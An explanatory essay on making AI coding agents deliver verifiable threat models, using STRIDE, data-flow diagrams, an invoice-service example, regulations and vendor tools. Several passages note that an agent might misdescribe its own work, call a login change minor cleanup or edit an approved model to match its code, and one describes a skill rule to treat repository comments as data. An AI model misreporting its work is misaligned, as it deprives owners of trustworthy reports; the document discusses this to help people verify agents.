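# Threat models as required deliverables from AI coding agents, and whether they can be verified

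## Threat models, data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

A threat model is a document that describes a system, the ways someone could attack it, the defences against those attacks and the assumptions behind the description. Microsoft has asked its developers for threat models since the early 2000s, and anyone who builds software with an AI coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and edits code on its own) can easily get one by asking the agent. Language models write fluent technical prose, so an agent's threat model will tend to look right even when it is wrong. If an agent must deliver a threat model with its code, can anyone tell whether it is sound?

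Suppose a small firm has an agent write an invoice service. Customers log in with a browser, read their invoices and pay them through an outside payment provider, and the service produces a PDF of each invoice. The agent delivers the code with a threat model. The code has three faults, none of which a reader of the threat model would suspect. Comparing the threat model's diagram with the code exposes one, and a test exposes another. A reader can find the third only by knowing what the firm's owner wants from the service, which is in neither the code nor the threat model.

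### The four questions

Practitioners commonly organise threat modeling around four questions. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by a group of specialists, lists them as what we are working on, what can go wrong, what we are going to do about it, and whether we did a good enough job. In a finished document, the answer to the first question is a diagram, the answer to the second is a list of threats, and the answer to the third is a set of mitigation claims. A mitigation claim is a statement that a named defence exists and stops a named threat.

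The Threat Modeling Manifesto defines the practice as analysing "representations of a system". The analyst works from a representation, so wherever it differs from the running system, the analysis does not describe what is actually running.

The questions come from Adam Shostack, who was in charge of threat modeling in Microsoft's development process in the 2000s and now trains and advises companies. In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) dates their wording to revisions between 2006 and 2014 and defends it almost word by word. He prefers "working on" to "building" because it keeps a team's attention on the part it is changing now, while "building" could lead the team to reopen the whole product. He prefers "going to do about it" to "fix" because a team may also accept a risk or drop a feature. His version of the last question lacks the word "enough",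 which colleagues on the manifesto added with beginners in mind.

That last question has changed most. By Shostack's account, it began as a largely mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram and had found some threats. Later it came to include whether the team had filed tickets and fixed the problems, and later still whether the work had been worth doing. An agent's threat model will pass the mechanical check almost by default. The "we" is also harder to apply to an agent, because the agent answers the first three questions and somebody else has to answer the fourth.

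### STRIDE and the Security Development Lifecycle

STRIDE, the usual aid to answering the second question, what can go wrong, is older than the questions. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a memo by two Microsoft employees dated 1 April 1999, recommended that every product team sort the threats to its design into six categories, whose initials form the name. The memo appeared in an internal journal and, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, stayed out of public view for more than a decade.

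Kohnfelder and Garg distinguish threats, vulnerabilities and attacks. A threat is any potential occurrence with an undesirable effect on the system. A vulnerability is a characteristic of the system that lets a threat occur, such as a missing access check. An attack is an action an intruder takes to exploit a vulnerability. By these definitions, a design can have threats before anyone has written code, so a team can look for them early.

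Each STRIDE category is the violation of a property that a secure system should have. The pairing below follows *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007), and the examples apply it to the invoice service.

| Category | Property at stake | Example in the invoice service |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone sends a payment notice in the payment provider's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes the amount on a stored invoice |
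| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies having changed a billing address |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A stranger reads a customer's PDFs |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests keeps the PDF software busy |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A customer's account acquires the rights of the firm's staff |

STRIDE's categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* warns that they are not a rigorous classification, since someone who gains higher privileges can usually tamper with data as well. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 magazine article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues that explained Microsoft's method to outsiders, discusses an attacker who deletes a salesperson's computer from a list of permitted systems. It classifies this as tampering, concedes that denial of service would fit as well, and advises readers not to worry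 about the label. Two sound threat models of the same system can therefore put the same threat in different categories, and a reviewer who compares only the categories will find disagreements that don't matter.

STRIDE became part of a formal process in 2004, when Microsoft rolled out the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of procedures for products with significant security or privacy risks, which include a threat model (Shostack, 2008). A Microsoft product did not count as "design complete" without a threat model, according to CODE Magazine's *Threat Modeling*, written by a co-author of the company's handbook on secure code. This is the closest precedent for requiring a threat model from an AI coding agent.

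*Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes a four-step process: draw the diagram, enumerate threats, mitigate them, and validate the result. Its validation heuristics include checking that the final diagram reflects the final code and that every threat has a mitigation. But Shostack says that much of the assurance came from the surrounding development process, in which individual people had to sign off that the model included all the trust boundaries and accurately described what they were building. An AI agent that signs off on a threat model has no job to lose if the model turns out to be wrong.

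Shostack's list of open research problems in the same paper includes comparing a threat model with code and deciding what to measure about a threat model. Hernan and colleagues had already conceded that no well-established measure of quality existed, so the difficulty of telling a sound threat model from a plausible one predates coding agents by many years. Shostack also counted teaching among the goals of the process, as human teams learned about their system's security by working through it. If an agent writes both the code and the threat model, the firm's staff may not learn any of this.

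### Design flaws and coding errors

Hernan and colleagues say the purpose of threat modeling is to find and correct security problems at the design level. *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014), from the IEEE Computer Society's Center for Secure Design, distinguishes bugs, which are problems in the implementation, from flaws, which result from mistakes or oversights in the design even if they eventually show up in code.

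A website where employees fetch their payslips might have a search function that builds a database query by pasting the employee's input into a command in SQL, the usual language for databases. An employee who types a fragment of SQL can then make the database run it. A programmer can repair this coding error, called SQL injection, on the line where it occurs.

The same site checks that a visitor has logged in and then returns the payslip whose number appears in the page's address. An employee who changes the number reads a colleague's payslip. Every line of code does what its programmer meant it to do, but nobody decided, or nobody wrote down, that employees may open only their own payslips. The site authenticates people but doesn't authorize them, and Arce and colleagues treat authorization as a separate, explicit check. The research organisation MITRE lists this weakness as CWE-862 in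 its catalogue of software weaknesses and defines it as the lack of an authorization check when someone tries to reach a resource or perform an action.

Static analysis tools, which scan source code without running it, are good at detecting the pasted query because the error has a recognisable pattern, in which text from outside enters a database command. The error in the payslip page has no such pattern. If the site also offers a staff newsletter to everyone who logs in, the code that serves the newsletter may look exactly like the code that serves the payslips, but be correct. To detect the payslip error, a scanner would need information about which documents the company treats as private.

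MITRE's entry, reproduced in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, similarly notes that automated static analysis can recognise common authorization libraries and configuration files but generally has difficulty with custom schemes, and that some functions are open to everyone by design. CVE Find's *CWE-862 Detail* reproduces the entry's detection ratings, which are "Limited" for automated static analysis and "High" for architecture or design review. Tools that probe a running system may find many or all of the interfaces that lack an authorization check, but a person still has to determine whether the business wanted one there.

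At least one commercial scanner has a rule for this problem, AWS's *Missing authorization* detector for Python code. The distinction between coding errors and design flaws is also less clear than the payslip site suggests. Arce and colleagues include even injection in their list of design flaws. Pasting a string into one query is a coding error, but giving every programmer on a team an interface that accepts only strings is a design decision that makes the same error likely everywhere.

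Design flaws also often break rules that nobody has written down. Hernan and colleagues work through an example system that collects sales figures, and ask what happens if one salesperson can claim credit for another's sales, which the customer never mentioned. They say that customers may never state such requirements and that designers have to infer them from the task. An agent has to make the same inference, usually from a shorter description.

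### The diagram of the invoice service

Threat modeling at Microsoft starts from a data-flow diagram, a graph with four kinds of element. External entities are people and systems outside the developers' control, and processes are running code. Data stores hold data at rest in files or databases, and data flows are arrows that show data moving between the other elements. Microsoft chose this notation, Shostack explains in his 2008 paper, because it is easy to understand and because many attacks on software involve data moving through the software. Diagrams at Microsoft typically had between 10 and 150 elements.

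The agent's diagram for the invoice service has 14 elements, near the bottom of that range. The external entities are the customer's browser and the payment provider. The processes are a web API, which answers all outside requests, and a PDF worker, which turns invoice data into documents. The data stores are a database and a file store for the finished PDFs. Eight data flows connect them.

| From | To | What it carries | Crosses the trust boundary? |
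|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's browser | Web API | Logins and requests | Yes |
| Web API | Customer's browser | Invoices and PDFs | Yes |
| Payment provider | Web API | Notices of payment | Yes |
| Web API | Database | New and changed records | No |
| Database | Web API | Stored records | No |
| Web API | PDF worker | Invoice data | No |
| PDF worker | File store | Finished PDFs | No |
| File store | Web API | PDFs for download | No |

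Customers pay on the provider's own site, so the traffic between browser and provider lies outside the system and has no arrow.

The last column depends on trust boundaries, which Microsoft added to the standard notation. A trust boundary is a line in the diagram where data or control passes between parts that are trusted to different degrees. Shostack describes the two sides as operating at different privilege levels. Microsoft's current guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, typically places these boundaries between the public internet and a private network, between virtual machines, or between separate processes on one computer. Calls across a boundary often need authentication and authorization, and data that crosses it may need validation. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* describes certain boundaries as the places where attackers can be expected to gain their first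 foothold.

Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. In the invoice service, they could be drawn in at least two ways, neither plainly wrong. The agent drew one boundary, with the browser and the payment provider outside it and everything else inside. A more suspicious analyst might add a second around the PDF worker, because it processes text that customers have typed, such as a billing address.

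The choice affects how much attention each flow gets. In their sales example, Hernan and colleagues consider a flow wholly inside a trust boundary, from a process to a database. A strict theorist would ignore it because both ends are trusted, while a practitioner would answer that anything can fail. Hernan and colleagues give more effort to the exposed flows and some to the protected one. They add that the database, which their diagram seems to place on the same machine as the process, may be on another machine, in which case the "protected" flow may be about as exposed as one that crosses the internet. The database's placement is therefore an assumption of the threat model that the code does not enforce. The agent's diagram contains the same unwritten assumption wherever a flow runs between the API and a store.

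A reviewer can check some properties of a diagram without looking at any code. Hernan and colleagues warn against data that appears from nowhere, data that is stored but never read, and data that moves from a person to a disk without passing through a process. The invoice diagram passes these tests, since both stores have a writer and a reader and every arrow has a process on at least one end. It would also pass if the agent had left out a ninth flow, because the rules only test whether the declared diagram, the one the agent delivers, is consistent with itself.

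### The threat table

In early threat modeling meetings at Microsoft, participants went round the diagram asking what the spoofing threat against each component was, then the tampering threat, and so on. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* describes how unsystematic this was and how it improved once people noticed that some categories make sense only for some kinds of element. For example, elevation of privilege does not apply to a data store, because a store operates at no privilege level. Only spoofing and repudiation really fit a person outside the system, since an attacker can impersonate that person and the person can deny having done something. All six categories apply to processes. Matching categories to elements in this way is called STRIDE-per-element, and applying it to a diagram produces a threat table with a cell for each pairing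 of an element with an applicable category.

| Element type | Applicable categories | In the invoice service | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | S, R | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Process | S, T, R, I, D, E | 2 | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Data store | T, I, D (and R for logs) | 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Data flow | T, I, D | 8 | 8 × 3 = 24 |
| Total | | 14 | 46 |

Versions of the chart differ only on whether repudiation applies to data stores. Hernan and colleagues leave it out. Microsoft's later explanation includes it because logs are the usual defence against repudiation, so an attacker may flood or damage them. A teaching handout from Rose-Hulman, which takes its chart from Shostack's 2014 textbook, has a question mark for this entry. Neither store in the invoice service holds logs, so each contributes three cells. If the firm kept an audit log in the database, the total would be 47.

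The chart summarizes experience at one company. Shostack traces it to two colleagues' unpublished analysis of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and of cases that Microsoft's security response team had handled. He does not claim that it applies universally, and says it concentrates on the kinds of issue for which Microsoft issues updates. He also notes that "information disclosure by external entity" would be a good description of some privacy issues, but the chart has no such cell. The chart therefore directs an analyst to forty-six places, but one cell can hold several threats, and a serious threat can fall outside all of them.

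The number does not depend on the code. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) states that once the diagram is known, STRIDE determines the list of potential threats automatically. This helped human teams, since Shostack had found that developers did much better with some structure than with brainstorming. But it makes a complete table less useful for judging an agent's work, because a short script can print all 46 headings from the diagram and a language model can put a sentence under each. The table also inherits every omission in the diagram. Omitting a data flow removes three cells, and omitting a process removes six plus those of its flows, without leaving a visible gap in the table.

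A variant called STRIDE-per-interaction considers more context by having the analyst examine each combination of origin, destination and what passes between them, using a larger chart of threats. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, illustrate it with a home monitoring system. A sensor passes data to a gateway that keeps no log, so the gateway can later deny having received it. An analyst who examined the sensor and the gateway separately could overlook this threat, because it arises from the exchange between them. In the invoice service, one interaction would be "the payment provider tells the web API that an invoice has been paid", which the per-element method splits across the rows for the provider, the flow and the API. Shostack's textbook recommends the variant for experts, though Mbaka and Tuma found no significant difference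 in precision or productivity between the two methods among 45 students.

Both variants still require the analyst to think. Microsoft's current guidance says that STRIDE may miss important design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" will catch, and calls this the most important and most difficult part of the work. Shostack was sceptical of this advice in 2008. He reported that many engineers found it meaningless and were reluctant to admit it, and he compared it to telling security experts to think like a professional chef. The two positions are compatible, because a chart helps people who would otherwise not know where to begin, but they still need to know what an attacker would want from their particular firm.

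### Two filled cells

The same guidance gives a usable standard for the text in a cell. A well-written threat states who the attacker is, what must already be true for the attack to work, what the attacker does, and what happens to the affected assets and users. An agent might fill in two cells for the invoice service as follows.

| | Payment provider: spoofing | Flow from web API to database: tampering |
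|---|---|---|
| Threat | A customer who learns the address where the API receives payment notices posts a forged notice for an unpaid invoice. The API marks the invoice as paid, and the firm stops asking for the money. | An attacker could modify data in transit, compromising its integrity. |
| Mitigation claim | The API checks a signature on every notice, using a secret that it shares with the provider, and rejects the notice if the check fails. | Encryption and input validation in line with best practices. |
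| Assumption | Nobody besides the firm and the provider has the secret. | None |

The payment cell meets the standard. The database cell is boilerplate that would fit any of the other seven flows, or a flow in a hospital's booking system. It leaves out who would attack and why, where they could reach traffic between the API and the database, and what the attack would do to the firm. Data in transit can be modified and encryption helps, but these claims are so general that no inspection of the invoice service could contradict them.

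In Mbaka and Tuma's experiment, when teams listed threat categories without describing how the threat would come about, the researchers scored the entries as false positives, even if the element and threat type were correct. A firm could apply a similar rule to an agent and remove the emptiest text by rejecting any cell that lacks an attacker, a precondition, an action or a consequence.

It would not remove specific text that is wrong. Services that take payments often check signatures on payment notices, so a language model can write the same sentence about the shared secret from general knowledge whether the code performs the check, performs it badly or omits it. The advantage of the payment cell is that someone can test it by sending the API a notice with a false signature and checking whether the invoice changes to "paid".

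## Writing the requirement for an agent

If the firm tells the agent only to "include a threat model", the testable cell about forged payment notices and the boilerplate cell about data in transit both satisfy the instruction. Standards bodies and regulators have written the same request for human developers, and the firm can borrow their wording. Some of their texts require developers to show that threat modeling took place, and others require something that an outsider can compare with the product. Proof that threat modeling took place is worth very little from an agent, because an agent can write meeting minutes in seconds. Minutes from human developers are at least weak evidence that several people spent an afternoon on the question.

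### What existing rules ask for

The usual US reference is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a catalogue of practices from NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST issued the final version 1.1 in February 2022 and took comments until January 2026 on a draft of the next edition, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, developers use threat modeling or a similar technique to help assess the software's risks, and they keep records of requirements, risks and design decisions for later audits. A qualified person who took no part in the design, automated tools, or both then review the design. Booth and colleagues suggest that the reviewers check whether the risk models "appear to adequately identify the risks".

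A reviewer could do all of this without opening the code, so these tasks mostly yield evidence that the activity took place. Booth and colleagues go further when they propose that developers add every mitigation to the software's security requirements, which gives later reviewers or testers something definite to look for. But they state that none of their examples is mandatory and that they don't intend the framework as a checklist. Anderson (2026), writing for the insurer GEICO, points out in *The Agentic SDLC* that a 2024 NIST supplement on generative AI covers the development of AI models but not the code that agents write.

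The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that maintains a list of recommended safeguards, asks even more plainly for proof of activity. According to *Conduct Threat Modeling*, a specification for assessing compliance with the list, the assessor first checks whether the organisation has a threat modeling process.

*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends that manufacturers submit a threat model, views of the security architecture and test results before they market a device. The testing should include evidence that the defences work against the threats in the model. An FDA reviewer can therefore compare the threat model with the diagrams and test reports, although the manufacturer supplies all three. The guidance is not binding, but the statute behind part of it, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, does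 bind makers of connected devices. The statute requires security plans, processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, and a list of software components, but it does not mention threat models.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, is binding, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers of products with digital elements must assess the product's cybersecurity risks, take the result into account from planning to maintenance, and update the assessment as appropriate while they support the product. They must also state whether and how the Act's security requirements apply to the product. The assessment goes into the technical documentation, along with a description of the architecture and test reports. Authorities can demand this documentation and, if they also have the product, compare it with the product. The Act does not prescribe STRIDE, a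 data-flow diagram or any other method, and "risk assessment" is a broader term than "threat model". The Act probably doesn't apply to the invoice service, since a firm that runs a website for its own customers is not placing a product on the market.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, removed threat modeling from the requirements in its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), which testers use to check web applications. *Secure Software Development Lifecycle* quotes the version 4 requirement, which was to verify the use of threat modeling "for every design change or sprint planning". It applied at the upper two of the standard's three levels. Version 5, which arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* dates to May 2025, mentions threat modeling only among the recommendations in an appendix. Yardeni (2026), a member of the working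 group, explains the change in *What's New in ASVS v5* under the heading "Properties over Process". The group considered whether an application would be specifically less secure without each requirement. It dropped architectural requirements and concentrated on verifiable goals.

Threat modeling fails that test because two identical applications are equally secure even if a team modeled the threats to only one of them. The firm can apply the same test to each sentence of its own instructions by asking what a reader would find in the product if the agent had complied. For example, "Reject payment notices without a valid signature" produces a signature check that a reader could find, while "Consider spoofing threats" produces nothing that anyone could find.

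Version 5 still requires documents when they record a decision that can't be determined from the code. Its authorization chapter requires documentation that defines who may use which functions and data, and separately requires the application to enforce those rules. The old version included a simple way to record such a decision in a feature's description: "I should not be able to view or edit anyone else's profile." A similar sentence about payslips would have exposed the flaw in the payslip site, because a tester could have checked it.

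### What agent products deliver now

Two large vendors already sell agents that write threat models. One is OpenAI's Codex Security, a companion to its coding agent, Codex. It searches a repository (where a project's code and history are stored) for vulnerabilities, starting by drafting a threat model. According to Vaughan's *Codex Security Plugin* (2026), the research preview came out in March 2026 and a command-line version followed three months later.

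According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, the system produces the draft by prompting a language model to summarise the architecture and the points where outside input enters, classifying the type of repository, running specialised extractors, and merging the results into a "project overview". Later steps use this overview to decide where to look and which findings to rank highest. The product then tries to reproduce suspected vulnerabilities in a sandbox.

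The overview answers only the first of the four questions, what we are working on. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* recommends that the overview name entry points, trust boundaries, assumptions about authentication, sensitive data and the areas the team wants reviewed first. Its example, four sentences about an API for account changes, contains no threats or mitigation claims. The example suits its purpose, which is to direct a scan, but a firm that accepted it as the threat model for a delivered service would have almost nothing to check.

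Users can rewrite the overview freely. OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* advises them to revise it after the first findings so that it matches their architecture, trust boundaries and business context. *Codex Security Agent* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the agent also refines the threat model when users adjust the severity of a finding. Through these edits, users can add knowledge that isn't in the code, such as which documents are private, but their mistakes can also affect every later scan. OpenAI cautions that the product does not replace human threat assessment.

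OpenAI sets a stricter standard in a "skill" for the same product. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular task. The copy on the skills.sh page *Security Threat Model* requires the agent to check its model for source-code evidence and runtime boundaries, and to keep hypotheses separate from findings. A shared model ends with a footer that names the repository and the version of the code, and the agent may reuse a stored model only if both match the current code. If the user supplies a threat model, the agent must leave it unchanged unless the user explicitly asks for a revision.

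The skill also tells the agent to treat what it reads in the repository as data to analyse and not to let it change the procedure, so a code comment telling reviewers to skip a folder should have no effect. However, if a policy or instruction file in the repository is specific enough, the agent may use it in place of a threat model. If a coding agent wrote that file, the scan that is supposed to check the coding agent's work starts from the coding agent's own account of the system.

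OpenAI's *security-threat-model*, a separate skill, instructs the agent to tie entry points, data flows and trust boundaries to the repository's actual structure and to state its assumptions about deployment. A firm can copy all of these instructions, but an agent can still write "source evidence" beside a claim that the source does not support.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers something closer to threat models in the Microsoft tradition. On 17 June 2026, AWS (2026) announced a public preview of threat modeling in its Security Agent, which takes design documents or source code and returns threats across the six STRIDE categories, with recommended mitigations. Developers can call it from coding tools such as Kiro and Claude Code. According to the AWS news blog, the agent maps the components and trust boundaries, identifies likely attackers and ranks the threats, and a threat model requested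 from Kiro is saved as a text file in the project folder.

A recommended mitigation differs from a claim that a mitigation is in place. "Verify signatures on payment notices" is good advice whether or not the invoice service already does so. None of AWS's announcements mentions a file, code version or test behind each mitigation. AWS (2026) calls the resulting models "more comprehensive" without giving a comparison. The firm could use such a product to find threats that its coding agent missed, but it would still need the agent to state which defences exist.

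### Before the code, after it, or both

The assessment specification for the Center for Internet Security's safeguard defines threat modeling as work on a design "before code is created". Changing a design takes less work than changing a finished program. Writing the threat model first also helps whoever has to verify an agent's work, because the threat model then contains statements that the code can violate.

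In an example from Yardeni's slides, a program sends a six-digit code to a user's phone and allows five attempts to enter it. Before the program is written, Yardeni sorts the risks into those the service will handle, including brute-force guessing of the code, and those the business accepts, such as an attacker taking over the victim's phone number. The first implementation had a limiter, but in a test it let through 47 of 50 attempts. It read the count, compared it with the limit and stored the new count as separate steps, so attempts that arrived together could pass before the count was updated. Because the threat model had already specified a limit of five, the result was plainly a failure.

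A threat model that an agent writes from finished code would probably describe the code better, but it could present a flaw as part of the design. For the payslip site, the agent could accurately report that the site authenticates employees and returns the payslip with the number in the address. A reviewer who compared this description with the code would find no discrepancy, even though the flaw is in both. Anderson makes a related point about coding agents in general. Human developers have knowledge of boundaries and trust that never reaches the code, and an agent lacks this knowledge unless someone writes it down. The agent therefore can't recover it by reading the finished code.

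The objection to threat modelling before coding is mainly that it is slow. Anderson considers threat modelling more necessary with agents than without them, but wants to abolish human-driven reviews as gates before coding because they are too slow and too far from the actual code. Apiiro, a security company, goes further in Help Net Security's *Apiiro introduces AI Threat Modeling to identify risks before code exists*, claiming that coding agents have made the old process irrelevant. It sells an automated replacement that drafts threat models from feature requests, adds security guidance to the coding prompt, and later compares the model with the implementation. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but by including the last step, Apiiro accepts that a threat model written before the code needs to be compared with the code afterwards.

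Speed is a weaker objection if the first model is short. The owner of a small firm can read a page with the diagram, the trust boundaries and the rules on who may see or change what. The 46 cells of the threat table can wait until there is code. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide*, which the web's main standards body wrote for specification authors, similarly asks whether the analysis is good enough for the current stage. Anderson also wants people to do their part earlier, at requirements and design, which is hard to reconcile with removing every human check before coding. Having the owner approve one page before coding starts seems a reasonable compromise.

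So the firm should ask for both a short model before coding and a full one with the code. It has to keep the short model fixed, or the two will agree at the end only because the agent edited the first to match the second. The repository history won't reliably show such edits if the agent has permission to rewrite it, but the owner can keep a copy of the approved short model. The agent must list and explain any differences in the full model, since designs do change for good reasons during coding. This method won't catch a misunderstanding of the business that the agent had from the start and the owner approved, because both models will contain it.

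### One agent or two

The agent that wrote the code has the best access to its own intentions. For example, it may still have in its context that it put the database on the private network because the instructions mentioned a hosting package, while a second agent would have to guess why. But if it overlooked a data flow while coding, it may well overlook it again while documenting. It will also tend to describe its own solution favourably.

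Booth and colleagues' review task calls for a human reviewer who had no part in the design "and/or" an automated review, so an organisation can satisfy it with tools alone. The task does not specify how independent a tool has to be. Two sessions of the same language model have separate contexts but the same training, so they could both miss the same threats involving, say, PDF software. Using a model from another company makes this less likely but may not prevent it.

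What the second agent reads matters at least as much as which AI model it runs on. If it is given the first agent's threat model and asked whether it is right, it starts from the first agent's list of elements. The best arrangement for the firm is therefore to have the coding agent write the threat model and a second agent derive its own from only the code and the owner's rules before seeing the first. The disagreements between the two lists are worth a person's time. The second agent should report differences and leave the first agent's text unchanged, as OpenAI's skill does with a threat model that a user supplies. For a small change to the invoice service, one agent and a few automatic checks may be enough.

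### Prose or a structured format

OpenAI's example overview and the two filled cells in the invoice service's table are both prose. Prose suits an explanation of why a customer would forge a payment notice, but a program cannot easily determine from it whether all 14 elements of the diagram appear, or whether every mitigation claim includes the name of a test. For those checks, the agent has to put the facts into fixed fields, and several open formats exist for this.

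| Format | Form of the model | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| pytm | A Python script that declares elements, flows and boundaries | Draws the diagram, lists threats from a built-in library, and can warn when the code is much newer than the script |
| Threagile | A text file in YAML, a simple notation for structured data | Applies built-in risk rules, writes a report, and tracks the status of each risk |
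| OWASP Threat Dragon | A diagram from a graphical editor, which saves it as structured text | Attaches threats and mitigations to elements, and lets the author mark an element as out of scope with a reason |
| CycloneDX | An inventory of software components and services | Records a service's addresses, authentication and data flows and whether using it crosses a trust boundary, and can pair claims with evidence |

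In pytm, an element can also list its source files, which gives the firm the link it needs between diagram and code. Threat Dragon is the easiest for the owner to view, but its files are less convenient to compare between versions because they also store each box's position on the screen. CycloneDX makes most sense for a firm that already has to supply a component list to its customers. None of the four requires a named test for a mitigation, so the firm has to add that rule itself.

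Both pytm and Threagile generate threat lists by applying rules to properties that the author declares, which is a weakness when the author is an agent. If the agent declares that the flow from the web API to the database is encrypted, the tool leaves out the threats that apply to unencrypted flows, even if the declaration is false. This error can be harder for a reader to catch than a false statement in prose, because the report may not mention the threat at all.

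A small firm does not need any of these tools. A YAML file with a few fixed fields and free text for the attacker's story is enough. A short script can check the file and turn it into a readable page for the owner.

### Which changes require an update

ASVS version 4 called for threat modeling at every design change or sprint planning, which suited human teams, whose sprints (work periods) typically last two weeks. Anderson estimates that a coding agent can go through a codebase hundreds of times a day, and no owner will read a revised threat model that often. OpenAI's skill has the strictest trigger. The version in the footer must match exactly, so any change to the code makes a stored model unusable for the next scan. This is sensible where a machine regenerates the model and no person has to approve it.

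The FDA's guidance distinguishes changes that may affect cybersecurity from changes that are unlikely to, and the firm needs a similar distinction. The firm should not let the agent sort the changes, because the agent could describe a change to the login code as minor cleanup. If the threat model lists the files that implement each element, a script can sort most changes by the files they touch. In the table below, a commit is a saved state of the code with its own identifier.

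| What happened | What has to follow |
|---|---|
| Any new commit | The script reruns the tests behind the mitigation claims, and the agent updates the commit that the model names |
| A change to a file that the model names | The agent rereads the cells for that element and states whether each still holds |
| A new file that no element names | The agent assigns it to an element or adds an element to the diagram |
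| A new element, flow or kind of data, a moved trust boundary, or a changed access rule | The agent revises the short model, and the owner approves it before coding starts |
| An event outside the code, or a year without a review | The owner rereads the assumptions and the accepted risks |

The script can't detect every change in the fourth row, because an agent may add a flow inside a file already listed in the threat model. Checking for such a flow requires comparing the diagram with the code.

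The events in the last row won't show up as changes to the code. The payment provider may change how it signs notices, or the firm may give an outside bookkeeper a login that the agent designed for staff. Booth and colleagues suggest reviewing all security requirements at least once a year, and sooner after a serious vulnerability or incident. They also recommend that developers periodically re-evaluate the exceptions they have approved. pytm's warning is a cruder reminder because it measures only how far the script's date lags behind the code's. A model may be wrong after a day, or still be fine after a long time if the code has barely changed.

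### A requirement for the invoice service

The firm could give the agent the following text.

1. Before you write code, deliver a one-page model with the data-flow diagram, the trust boundaries, and a rule for each kind of data that states who may read it and who may change it. Mark every rule that you inferred yourself. Wait for the owner's approval.
2. With the code, deliver the full threat model as a structured file that names the commit it describes. List every difference from the approved page and give the reason.
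3. For each element and each data flow, name the files that implement it at that commit. If the implementation lies outside the repository, say where.
4. For each threat, state the attacker, the precondition, the action and the consequence. Mark it as a finding if you can point to evidence in the code or from a test, and otherwise as a hypothesis.
5. For each mitigation claim, name the code that provides the defence and a test that fails if someone removes it. If you cannot write such a test, say so beside the claim.
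6. List all assumptions separately. For each, name the threats that depend on it and a person or company who could confirm it.
7. List what you did not examine, with the reason.

The entry for a forged payment notice would then look like this, with invented names for the commit and the files.

```yaml
commit: 4f2a91c
element: payment provider
files: [api/payments.py]
threat:
  category: spoofing
  attacker: a customer with an unpaid invoice
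  precondition: knows the address that receives payment notices
  action: posts a forged notice for the invoice
  consequence: the API marks the invoice as paid
  status: hypothesis
mitigation_claim:
  defence: the API rejects notices without a valid signature
  code: api/payments.py, verify_notice
  test: tests/test_payments.py, test_rejects_false_signature
assumptions: [A1]
```

A script can confirm that the commit exists, that it contains both files, and that the test passes. It can't determine whether `verify_notice` checks the signature, or whether the test would fail if it didn't. The entry is still more useful than the earlier table, because a reviewer who doubts the claim knows which few lines to read and which test to try. The boilerplate cell about the database would fail at clause 4.

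The requirement does not specify how many threats to list, because filler in all 46 cells would make the useful entries harder to find. An agent that finds no threat for a cell may say so and give a reason. No wording of the requirement can settle whether the list is long enough.

The separate list of assumptions covers things the diagram doesn't show. A1 would be that only the firm and the provider have the signing secret. A2 might be that the database and the web API share a private network. The owner may not know what a private network is, but the hosting company can confirm the assumption, which is why clause 6 requires a name.

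Clause 7 is the one an agent is most likely to treat as a formality. For the invoice service, an honest list of what is out of scope might include the payment provider's own site, the hosting account's settings, the internals of the PDF software and the backups. W3C likewise recommends recording what remains out of scope. The list keeps readers from assuming that the backups are safe because nothing was said about them, and the firm can use it to decide where to spend money if it hires a specialist for a day. An agent could abuse the clause by listing everything difficult, so the owner should be able to send an item back. The clause will not catch items that the agent omits because it never thought of them.

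The inferred rules in clause 1 may be the most valuable part of the document. If the agent writes "customers may read only their own invoices (inferred)", the owner can agree at a glance. A rule about the firm's own staff would take the owner longer, because small firms often have unwritten arrangements. The agent can ask about such an arrangement only if it suspects one exists, so the owner should also check for missing rules.

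## How good are the threat models that language models write

A well-worded requirement makes an agent's threat model easier to check, but the firm can't use it to predict how many mistakes the agent will make. Researchers usually measure these mistakes with two numbers. Precision is the share of listed threats that are correct, and recall is the share of real threats that are listed. If the invoice service had 20 real threats and the agent listed ten, eight of them correct, precision would be 80% and recall 40%.

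### How well human analysts do

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 final-year computer science master's students apply STRIDE, and measured their precision, recall and number of valid threats per hour. Later researchers adopted the same measures, but the students' results are a weak guide to how professionals would perform.

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, instead observed professionals from the automotive industry analyzing a mobile app that drivers and technicians use to update a vehicle's electronic control units. A team of three used STRIDE-per-element, and a team of four used eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first decide which assets matter most and then look only for threats to those. Each team had six hours.

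The STRIDE team documented 27 threats, and the researchers judged 12 correct and none wrong. They could not assess the other 15, which were placed sensibly in the diagram and agreed with the team's assumptions but described neither a realistic attack nor a vulnerability. One such entry read: "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked."

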